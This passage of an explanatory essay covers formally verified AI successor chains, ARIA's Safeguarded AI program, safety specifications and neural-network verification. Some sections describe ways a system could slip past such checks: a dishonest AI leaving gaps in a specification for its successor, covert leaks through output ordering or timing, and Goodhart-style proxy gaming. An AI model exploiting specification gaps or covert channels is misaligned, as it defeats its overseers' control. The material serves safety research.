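Kumar and Fallenstein made some progress with another version of the library that turns as many definitions as possible into axioms. They also automated the translation of statements between copies of the logic. Milawa avoids most of this work because its levels only compare proofs with other proofs. Its logic also has no types and closely resembles its programming language.

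### What the attempt cost

In 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that building the agent looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the prerequisites. Those four would have equaled the total effort that went into Milawa and Jitawa, and the grant could have paid for only a small part of that work.

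Two years later, Creighton interviewed Kumar, then at DeepMind, in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019). Kumar said it was a massive undertaking to prove a theorem about several steps of self-replacement in a HOL prover. He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a proof and a prototype would require.

These effort figures are for a world with completely known rules and a safety property that takes one sentence to describe. Most of the work went into general tools that later projects can reuse, so a second agent should take much less effort than the first. The estimate assumed that people would write the proofs, but AI provers could now do some of that work. Builders would still need a language that can safely run new code and a practical way to move between the two copies of the logic.

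### What carries over to AI successors

Milawa supports the central idea of letting an untrusted system find the proofs that justify its own use. It also provides a reason to take small steps even when the prover is honest, since a proof that goes directly from a simple checker to a very capable system may be too long to build. Intermediate systems can make the proof manageable if each one accepts larger inference steps than the last.

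Milawa and CakeML also show how to extend a guarantee from a program's description to the code that runs. This matters for AI because a proof about a successor's design is of little use if the software that runs the successor contains a serious error.

The specifications are harder to transfer. Milawa used the same fidelity claim for all ten changes of checker, and a compiler must always preserve the behavior of the program it translates. In both cases, an existing system or program defines what counts as correct, so nobody has to describe good behavior in the outside world. As with the doubling program, this standard works for a faster version of the same system but not for a more capable successor.

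Creighton quotes Kumar's view that building a safe agent is "largely independent of what 'safe' means". This reasonably describes the machinery for approving successors, which could in principle work with any property that people can state exactly. But the property determines how many definitions a proof needs, and the Botworld project was already struggling with the definitions for a simulated world.

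Davis also chose all of Milawa's levels himself, and people have verified the translation method that produces a compiler's successors. Neither chain had to approve an unfamiliar design from an untrusted proposer, although Milawa's kernel would allow it. The Botworld agent was supposed to approve such designs repeatedly, with successors that would approve successors of their own. It is therefore the closest of these projects to the proposal for AI, but it was also the only one without a working chain when its researchers reported their results.

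## Stating formally what a successor must satisfy

A specification for an AI successor that acts in the real world has to describe at least part of that world, unlike the specifications for Milawa and CakeML. People also have to decide which of the successor's effects are acceptable.

A prover can't make that decision for them. It can prove any number of true statements about a successor's code, such as that its memory use stays below a limit or that its output is never exactly seven characters long, but the code doesn't show which of these statements matter. An AI prover can use people's writing to guess what they want, but the checker can confirm only that the successor fits the guess.

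### From compilers to mobile robots

A compiler's specification needs to describe very little of the world. It compares a source program with a target program, and both have exact meanings once someone has defined the two languages.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's research program, points out that a specification about a system's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as resistance to inputs altered to fool the system, but not physical safety. A specification of physical safety has to refer to events in the environment, so someone has to model the environment mathematically.

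One example is a warehouse robot that must never touch a person while it is moving. It travels at 2 meters per second and its brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second, so it stops in 1 second, after traveling 1 meter. If people move at up to 3 meters per second, someone could come 3 meters closer in that time. The robot therefore has to start braking when anyone comes within 4 meters, and stay still until they leave.

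The argument relies on premises about the brakes, people's speed and the sensors, which must detect everyone within 4 meters. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs two seconds and 2 meters to stop, and a person can cover 6 meters in that time, so the safe distance is 8 meters. The proof for 4 meters applies only to the dry floor.

The model allows people to make any movement at up to 3 meters per second, rather than predicting where they will walk, and the proof covers all of these movements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling human behavior this way because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an AGI, and people probably couldn't understand it. But a model that allows too much movement makes the robot useless. If the model allowed for people moving at 10 meters per second, the safe distance would be 11 meters, and the robot would hardly move in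 a busy warehouse.

### Serious harm

Specifying that an AI system must not cause serious harm is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether recommending aspirin is harmful, for example, depends on the person's health, their other medicines and the dose. The world model would need to include all of this, and similar facts about every other subject the chatbot discusses.

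One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes is harmful. This specification can use a less detailed model of the world, but it requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

An absolute ban on harm can exclude every system. Some hospital patients will die whatever an AI recommends, so no system could guarantee that none of them do. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The world model then has to estimate what would have happened to patients without the system, which nobody can observe directly. The specification must also define "doing nothing", since a system that already runs a power grid could cause a blackout by stopping.

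People often use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. This may work well until a system optimizes for it. A system trying to reduce complaints might find that the easiest way is to make complaining difficult. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning. A proxy that worked for the early systems in a verification chain may therefore fail for a later one.

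AI systems can also try to learn what people value from their behavior, but many explanations can fit the same behavior, even with unlimited data. Someone who always takes the stairs may like exercise or be afraid of elevators. If that person broke a leg, a robot helper would need to know which explanation was right.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. For example, a robot that must keep the chance of touching anyone below one in a million can stop adding precautions once it has done so, whereas a robot that must minimize that chance always has a reason to add more, however extreme.

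### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) divides a safety guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. This verifier includes the component that finds the proof, whereas Kumar and Fallenstein's only checks it.

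Their examples show how quickly the world model grows:

| System | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Program that translates C code into Rust | The new code behaves like the old and lacks certain security flaws | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Self-driving car | Driving rules in order of priority, with a smaller set for unfamiliar situations | The car's parts, other road users, roads and weather |
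| Medical diagnosis system | Precise diagnoses and effective treatments | The human body and outside causes of disease |

An engineer could start writing the first specification today. The entry for the medical system only describes what a specification would have to capture, and a formal version would have to define "effective treatment" for every disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which means no specification, to Level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Hand-written specifications for limited properties, such as the robot's, are at Level 3. They rank world models on a similar scale. A simulator whose workings nobody understands is at Level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is at Level 4. One system can combine several levels, with a strict model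 of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### Guarantees from an approximate model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for what such a proof guarantees when the world model may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the robot makes one decision a minute, or 1,440 a day, and the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong each time. The guarantee for a whole day is then 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%. Raising it to 99% would require cutting the model's chance of error to about 1 in 143,000 per decision. The robot will probably do better than the guarantee, because most errors in the model won't lead to a collision.

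The value of ε is hard to estimate for a capable system. Suppose a system can choose from 1,000 plans, and the model predicts the results of 999 correctly but greatly overrates the last one. Someone who tests plans at random will find an error about once in 1,000 tries. A system that picks the plan with the best predicted result may choose the overrated one every time. The estimate of ε therefore has to hold for the actions the system will choose.

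Engineers can reduce this risk by having the system check the model's assumptions while it runs. The warehouse robot could measure its braking and slow down if the floor was slippery. This helps only with assumptions that someone thought to monitor.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal methods will not provide strong guarantees about AI in the physical world, and that at best they would provide guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. Even with complete rules, a prediction would need data about initial conditions that nobody has, such as the state of a person's cells.

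Omohundro replied that physicists do know the basic laws for everyday conditions. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that current theories account for everything people ordinarily experience, and that the gaps concern conditions such as those in black holes and the early universe. Another participant objected that nobody can use these laws to work out from scratch how water freezes. Engineers use different approximations for different materials and rely heavily on experiments. This is compatible with Carroll's claim, since laws can be complete even if the calculations are impossibly long.

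Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate every movement. The energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the center. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can't exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter and an energy of 2 joules, the weight stays within 20 centimeters of the center forever. The proof needs only the starting energy, not the exact position and speed. This partly answers the objection about missing data, but a critic doubted that a complex neural network would have such a convenient property.

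The objection about initial conditions is stronger in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation. Dickson's example is deciding whether a DNA sequence could cause harm. Omohundro would avoid this question by having DNA synthesis machines make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authority, and by proving that the hardware enforces this rule. The proof would cover only the hardware, so people would still have to judge the sequences.

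Omohundro argued that engineers already have precise rules that produce safe bridges, and that Lean could check whether an AI's design follows them. A critic replied that these rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He wanted proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers, but people would then have to specify that class correctly.

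Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by noting that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This suggests an AI could have such a model, but not that people could understand it well enough to audit it.

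Dickson's argument is strong against a proof that an AI will never harm anyone, but much weaker against proofs about software and purpose-built hardware. Omohundro said he mainly wanted proofs for such "mundane" purposes. That focus suits the first systems in his Scaffolding Strategy, whose specifications concern hardware and copying, but it leaves the later systems without a specification.

### Proofs that missed the attack

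Cryptographers have long tried to specify what attackers can do. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2013) describes several systems that failed despite having a security proof.

In Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption system, the user multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a public number n. To encrypt a message m, a sender squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder. To decrypt it, the user finds a square root, which is easy with the two primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could find these square roots efficiently without the primes could also factor n. Mathematicians believe factoring is hard for large numbers, although nobody has proved it.

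A small example shows how the proof works. Let n be 77, or 7 × 11. Suppose someone picks 10, squares it and divides by 77, which leaves a remainder of 23. The squares of four numbers below 77 leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. A method for finding square roots is given only 23 and 77, so its answer can't depend on which of the four the person picked. If it returns 45, the person subtracts 10 to get 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 32 gives 11 in the same way. The other two answers, 10 and 67, don't give either prime, so the person tries again with another number.

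Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could get the same help from the user. The user can find square roots, so an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting 23 and revealing the result has a good chance of learning the primes. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it assumed that the attacker had no such help.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by using the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure a computer's power consumption or the radiation it emits, which most security proofs don't cover.

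Muehlhauser also describes a digital signature system from 2007 that other researchers broke two years later because its four-page proof contained a mistake. A proof checker could have caught that mistake, but it would have accepted a correct proof of Rabin's theorem. With machine checking, a larger share of the remaining risk therefore comes from the specifications. Ammann similarly expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them.

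Muehlhauser thought a specification of friendly AI would be much harder to write than a security specification, because it involves a lot of philosophy and people are notoriously bad at philosophy.

### Leaks that a specification permits

A specification can also allow too much. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list a user's messages in any order. The server can then use whatever order is fastest, but it can also choose an order that depends on someone else's mail. For example, it could list an employee's messages oldest first if the boss has an email about layoffs, and newest first otherwise.

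Every list the server produces is correct, so a proof that it meets the specification would be valid. A list of twenty messages can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so its order can carry 61 bits of information, enough to spell any 12-letter word.

The same problem is harder for a compiler, because its specification has to leave it free to find better translations. If the compiler runs on a server with many customers, it could use its choice of translation to reveal one customer's code to another.

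Chlipala suggests giving the system a menu of acceptable behaviors, each of them deterministic, meaning that the same permitted information always leads to the same result. The system chooses one behavior and keeps to it. For the email server, the two specifications look like this:

```
Any order:  In every situation, the server lists the
            user's messages in some order.

Menu:       There is one sorting rule on the menu that
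            the server uses in every situation.
```

The menu might include sorting by date and sorting by sender. Both rules use only the employee's own messages, so the boss's mail can't affect the list. The server's choice of rule could still reveal a little, but the system "gets to surprise us exactly once," as Chlipala puts it, and the choice can't reveal anything about mail that arrives later.

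He imagines applying this to an AI that designs factories, where every behavior on the menu respects human rights but the designs differ greatly. The menu would stop the AI from using its freedom differently in each case. But someone would first have to establish that every behavior on it respects human rights, which requires a specification of human rights.

The email server could also leak information through timing. It might always sort by date but take slightly longer when the boss has more mail. A stricter specification can treat the response time as part of the answer and require that it also depend only on the employee's own messages. Even then, the server might take the same total time but write to memory at different moments, which a spy with a program on the same cloud service might be able to detect.

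Chlipala's work includes proofs that a compiler doesn't introduce timing leaks. Such a proof covers only the kinds of observation that its specification lists. A more capable successor might send information through a channel that nobody had thought to list.

### Fixed and changing specifications

The first specification in a chain may therefore stop protecting people even if every successor meets it. For example, a specification that allows a system to communicate only through one monitored cable may be enough if the system proves theorems. But if a successor uses the same cable to advise a government, the specification doesn't limit what advice it can give.

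The world model can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so people should assume that conditions will change after they deploy it. In the warehouse, the limit of 3 meters per second would no longer hold once people started riding scooters.

People could allow a revision only if a proof shows that every system meeting the new specification also meets the old one. After any number of such revisions, every approved system would still meet the original specification. But this rule has the same drawback as Amin's gate, because it never allows a requirement to be relaxed. If someone had set the robot's braking distance at 40 meters by mistake, no later revision could reduce it.

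If people can relax requirements, small changes can add up to a much weaker specification. Suppose the first version limits the chance of a serious accident to 0.1% a year, and each of 25 revisions raises the limit by a tenth of its current value. Each change is small, but the final limit is about 1.1% a year, nearly 11 times the original. People can catch this by comparing each revision with the first version as well as the previous one.

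That comparison becomes difficult when the world model changes. An early model might represent people as circles on a floor plan, while a later one represents bodies and injuries. Someone has to decide how the old terms correspond to the new ones, and no checker can confirm that the correspondence preserves what people meant. A requirement can also become weaker even if its wording stays the same. If a new model leaves out hearing damage, a system can more easily keep "the probability of injury" below 0.1%. People therefore need to review changes to the model as carefully as changes to the specification.

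### Specifications drafted by AI

AI systems could help with these reviews. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Such cases are especially useful because people are often better at judging an example than a formula.

Suppose two AI systems each draft a specification for the email server, and one allows messages in any order while the other requires a fixed sorting rule. A prover searches for behavior that only one draft permits and finds a server that changes the order according to the boss's mail. A person who would never have noticed the gap in the first draft can see that this server is unacceptable. Even if the prover shows that the drafts are equivalent, both may have the same gap, particularly if the same AI wrote them.

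Another check looks for contradictory assumptions. If one part of a draft assumes that the robot's speed is at most 2 meters per second and another assumes that it is at least 3, no situation satisfies both. Every safety claim then follows from the assumptions, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Asking for one concrete situation in which all the assumptions hold would expose the mistake.

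Such checks can reveal errors, but they can't show that a specification matches what people intended, because the intention isn't written in a formal language. In a 2026 paper, S. K. Lahiri calls intent formalization, the task of translating what people intend into a formal specification, a "grand challenge" for reliable coding with AI agents.

The problem is worse if the AI is dishonest. An AI that writes both the specification and the successor can leave a gap in the specification for the successor to exploit. Giving the two jobs to different systems helps only if the systems don't cooperate. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help people with formal methods still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

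Some decisions shouldn't be left to an AI even if it is honest. For example, a specification that permits a 0.1% risk of a serious accident reflects a judgment about how much risk people should have to accept. ARIA's program includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about such limits and combine their views.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA originally planned to test some of the hardest claims about specifications. The aim of Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to show that people can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world. Experts without mathematical training would use new software to model complex systems such as power grids and epidemics. A separate team would develop AI that could work with these models, and other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper.

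ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialized capabilities. ARIA canceled that part of the program and moved its £18 million to the modeling and proof software. Ammann, who now directs the program, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient.

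Its first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. An earlier American program had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with people aboard, but the proofs took a great deal of work, which Ammann hopes AI will reduce.

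According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the program has £59 million in funding and accepts cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis. Teams will build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and must clearly state their assumptions and what attackers can do. A separate team will then attack each system, which will test the specifications as well as the code, since a successful attack could expose a mistaken assumption like Rabin's. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity competition.

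In August 2026 ARIA moved the program's parent research area, which Dalrymple (2023) described in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without affecting existing funding. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the software improves, but for now ARIA is focusing on systems whose specifications require much less knowledge of the physical world.

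## Successors that are trained neural networks

A good specification is of little use if nobody can prove that the successor meets it. People wrote the programs in the chains described so far, so a proof could follow the programmer's reasoning about why the program worked. The most capable AI systems now, however, are neural networks. A training program adjusts a network's billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network's outputs fit the training data, and nobody writes down why the final numbers work.

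The code that runs a network is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. People could verify it like other software, but a harmless network and a dangerous one can run on the same code and differ only in their weights.

### A network with two units

Networks consist of many simple units. A common type, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with two such units reads a sensor value x between −2 and 2 and calculates how far to open a valve, y:

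```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, x - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. Trying a few values of x doesn't cover the values in between. A neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove such properties, works with the whole range at once. It can do this in several ways:

- **Ranges.** h1 is between 0 and 2, and h2 is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it combines the highest h1 with the lowest h2. When h1 is 2, x is 2, so h2 is 1.
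- **Straight lines.** h1 is never above (x + 2)/2, and h2 is never below (x − 1)/4. Therefore y is at most (x + 2)/2 − (x − 1)/2, which is 1.5 for every x.
- **Separate cases.** If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so y is 0. If x is at least 0, h1 is exactly x. Since h2 is never below (x − 1)/2, y is at most x − (x − 1), or 1.

Only the last method proves the specification. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes another way to track how values depend on each other. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a center by moving limited distances in fixed directions. Here x is 2ε, with ε between −1 and 1. The units receive 2ε and 2ε − 1, and the shared ε shows how these inputs are related, which their separate ranges do not.

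Checking each case separately can always give an exact answer, but each unit is either on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers usually need to check far fewer, because many units stay on or stay off across the whole input range, and one straight-line bound can settle many cases together.

Some networks seem to offer no such shortcut. A logic puzzle might ask for true or false values that satisfy many clauses, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per clause, plus a few units to exclude values other than 0 and 1, can signal when all the clauses hold. Proving that the network never gives this signal means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and every known method for that takes exponential time in the worst case. *The 7th International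 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode such puzzles.

### What verifiers can establish

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, has taken place every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Participants choose their tools' settings before the organizers publish the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

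The 2026 tasks included the following:

| Network's job | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulated quadcopter stable | 275 | It stays stable within a given region |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules about its advice |
| Classify small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives shifts of up to 1/255 in every color value |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance |
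| Classify photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | The label survives small changes to selected pixels |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting problems into separate cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The main track included only tasks that at least half the participants had voted for. Only 18 tasks involved the largest network, and some of those changed a single pixel.

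Vibecheck came second with 3,108 tasks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. In a verification chain, an AI-written prover is acceptable because a separate checker examines its proofs. But the competition doesn't require a tool to output a proof when it reports that a property holds, so people have to trust the tool. The organizers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or missing a counterexample. They hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

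Rounding causes another problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while real networks use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that ignoring this difference makes the verifiers' conclusions irrelevant. This seems too strong when the output stays well within its limit. The valve's true maximum is 1 and its limit is 1.2, so ordinary rounding errors would not matter. They could matter if the limit were exactly 1, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can depend on the software that runs the network.

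### The distance to frontier models

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says a large language model has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

The properties to be verified differ even more than the sizes. Most image tasks concern tiny changes to one picture, but a safety property for a language model would have to cover every conversation the model might have. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try every input in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten fragments.

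A verifier can avoid this if people restrict the inputs to a set with a simple formal description, but users don't keep to such a set. One could also train a model so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, this reduces accuracy, and the guarantees are too weak to justify it.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

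The proof about the valve was short because it was clear how its two units worked together. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a larger network also shortens the proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what method it has learned. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

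There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, the researchers examined the weights. They found that the networks give each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copy the numbers with the most weight to the output.

The first shortcut uses the way these transformers average their inputs. For example, suppose the input is 9, 30, 12, 5. If a network answers correctly whenever 30 and the final 5 appear with only 9s or only 12s, it must also answer correctly when 9 and 12 appear together. A proof therefore needs to consider combinations of only three different numbers. Even shorter proofs group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for each part of the network separately.

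| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring that some parts barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The three-number proof takes about 4 million times less computation than running every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. The two-number proof takes a further 16 times less computation but loses another 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of computation, so the difference between them comes from how much of the researchers' knowledge of the network each proof uses.

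Gross and colleagues identify small irregularities in the weights as the main obstacle. The explanation of the network leaves them out, so the proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. In one part of the network, this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Their new explanation led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and computing the guarantee was three times faster than trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a general way to measure how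 accurate and simple an explanation is.

The program that computes the guarantee never overstates a network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false. An untrusted AI could therefore supply the explanation, as the suggester supplies a proof in Kumar and Fallenstein's design. But a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows errors on up to one input in 20, and a hostile user could search for those inputs.

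Researchers had long studied networks that do modular addition, the kind of addition used on a clock face, without explaining one of their layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that layer as an approximate way of calculating an integral. With this explanation, bounding the layer's error takes much less computation than trying every input.

People still had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of features. The proof compares this description with the real activity, one layer at a time:

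```
error after a layer <= K * (error before it) + new error
```

K limits how much a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is 0.15 after four layers but more than 10,000 after 20. The researchers tried their method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got useful bounds for single layers of one type but not for the whole model.

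### What Rice's theorem rules out

Such proofs can exist despite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever opens the valve past 1.2. Given any program P, they could write another program that runs P without touching the valve and then, if P finishes, opens the valve to 2. This new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so the test would reveal whether P finishes. Turing showed that no program can do this for every P.

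Rice's theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the doubling program, and tests that sometimes answer "not proved". The approval step in a verification chain is a test that can answer "not proved", since it can reject safe successors.

Some safe programs can never be proved safe. If they all could, people could test any program by running it while searching for a proof of its safety. An unsafe program would eventually break the safety rule, and a safe one would eventually be proved safe, so the test would correctly classify every program, which no test can do. Designers can avoid the unprovable programs by developing each successor together with its proof.

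The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network that processes one input of limited size, because the calculation always finishes and there are finitely many inputs. The obstacle there is the amount of computation needed to check them.

### Verifying the training program

People write the training program, so they could verify it instead of the network. A proof could show that the program uses only approved data and adjusts the weights as intended, which would rule out some bugs and some kinds of tampering.

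A proof that the training program is correct doesn't show what the network learns. If the data contains harmful examples, a correct program will train the network to imitate them. Even with good data, similar training can produce quite different weights. Wu and colleagues trained all their networks for the same task, but fewer than half received the 95% guarantee.

A theorem about what training always produces would be more useful. Gross and colleagues mention a proof that training creates a known mechanism in a heavily simplified two-layer transformer, but nothing comparable exists for a frontier model. Statistical guarantees about the results of a known training procedure also exist, but they leave some chance that a particular network will behave badly.

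### Turning a network into ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then deploy ordinary code instead of the networks. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well. A small change in a weight causes a small change in the output, so training can improve the weights gradually, whereas a search through Python programs can't make gradual improvements in this way. After training, a network is just one way to carry out a calculation.

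Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated system then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that used the same method, going through the digits and carrying where necessary. They proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

This result is encouraging because the translation was automatic. But addition has an exact specification and a short, already known method. Many skills people want from a language model, such as judging whether an argument is convincing, have neither. Tegmark expects that most of a large model's parameters store facts, and that people could move these into a database and verify only the small part that contains methods. Verifying that part would not ensure that the facts are correct, and the methods may be hard to separate from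 the facts.

In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write both code and proof from a given specification in 82% of tests in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures suggest that writing the verified code may become routine for small programs, but they don't measure whether AI can extract a method from a network.

A network could also write what it has learned as code. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this might require an AI at least as capable as a person, in which case the method would be available only after the danger had arrived. So they also propose having a separate AI study the network from outside. Either AI might leave out part of what the network has learned, and the code could then meet its specification but be less capable than the network.

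### Building from provable parts

Developers can also choose or train networks that are easier to verify. In the 2026 competition, one set of tasks required proofs about safety certificates for nine simulated control problems. A certificate is a network of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that marks some states as safe. A verifier must show that every marked state meets the safety limits and that the state after it is also marked. This is the same induction as in the tank example, and the proof covers every possible state within set bounds.

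Certificates work here because the systems have only two to six variables and a mathematical description of how they behave. For the quadcopter, that description is a small trained network that approximates the real motion, so whether the proof holds for the real quadcopter depends on how good the approximation is.

For image networks, provability has a clear price. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks of the same design to resist changes of different sizes:

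| Largest change to each color value | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Training a network to withstand larger changes lowered its ordinary accuracy by more than 26 percentage points. Verification was still slow for some images, and in tests of six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each.

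### Checking outputs and the software around a network

The last approach checks the network's actions without proving anything about the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an AI nobody understands could submit a proof with each action it recommends. This is the suggester-verifier design again, with the network as the suggester.

Requiring a proof of safety before a machine acts suits actions with exact limits, such as opening a valve. It works less well where harm is hard to define. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require such a proof, but Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A network that only gives advice can also do harm without operating a machine that checks proofs.

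Another option is to verify a small filter in front of a large model. One competition task uses networks with about 4,000 parameters that recognize certain sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. An unverified language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier takes a question and a set of rewordings, finds the smallest range for each number that includes them all, and tries to prove that the filter recognizes everything within those ranges. The proof doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside them.

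Checking a network's outputs lets people replace the network without verifying the new one, as with any untrusted prover. It is also the only approach here that doesn't become harder as the network grows, but the chain then guarantees only what the checks cover.

### Whether provable systems can compete

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace generally capable AI. He expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. Developers would then keep using neural networks for those tasks, and people would still have to deal with the risks.

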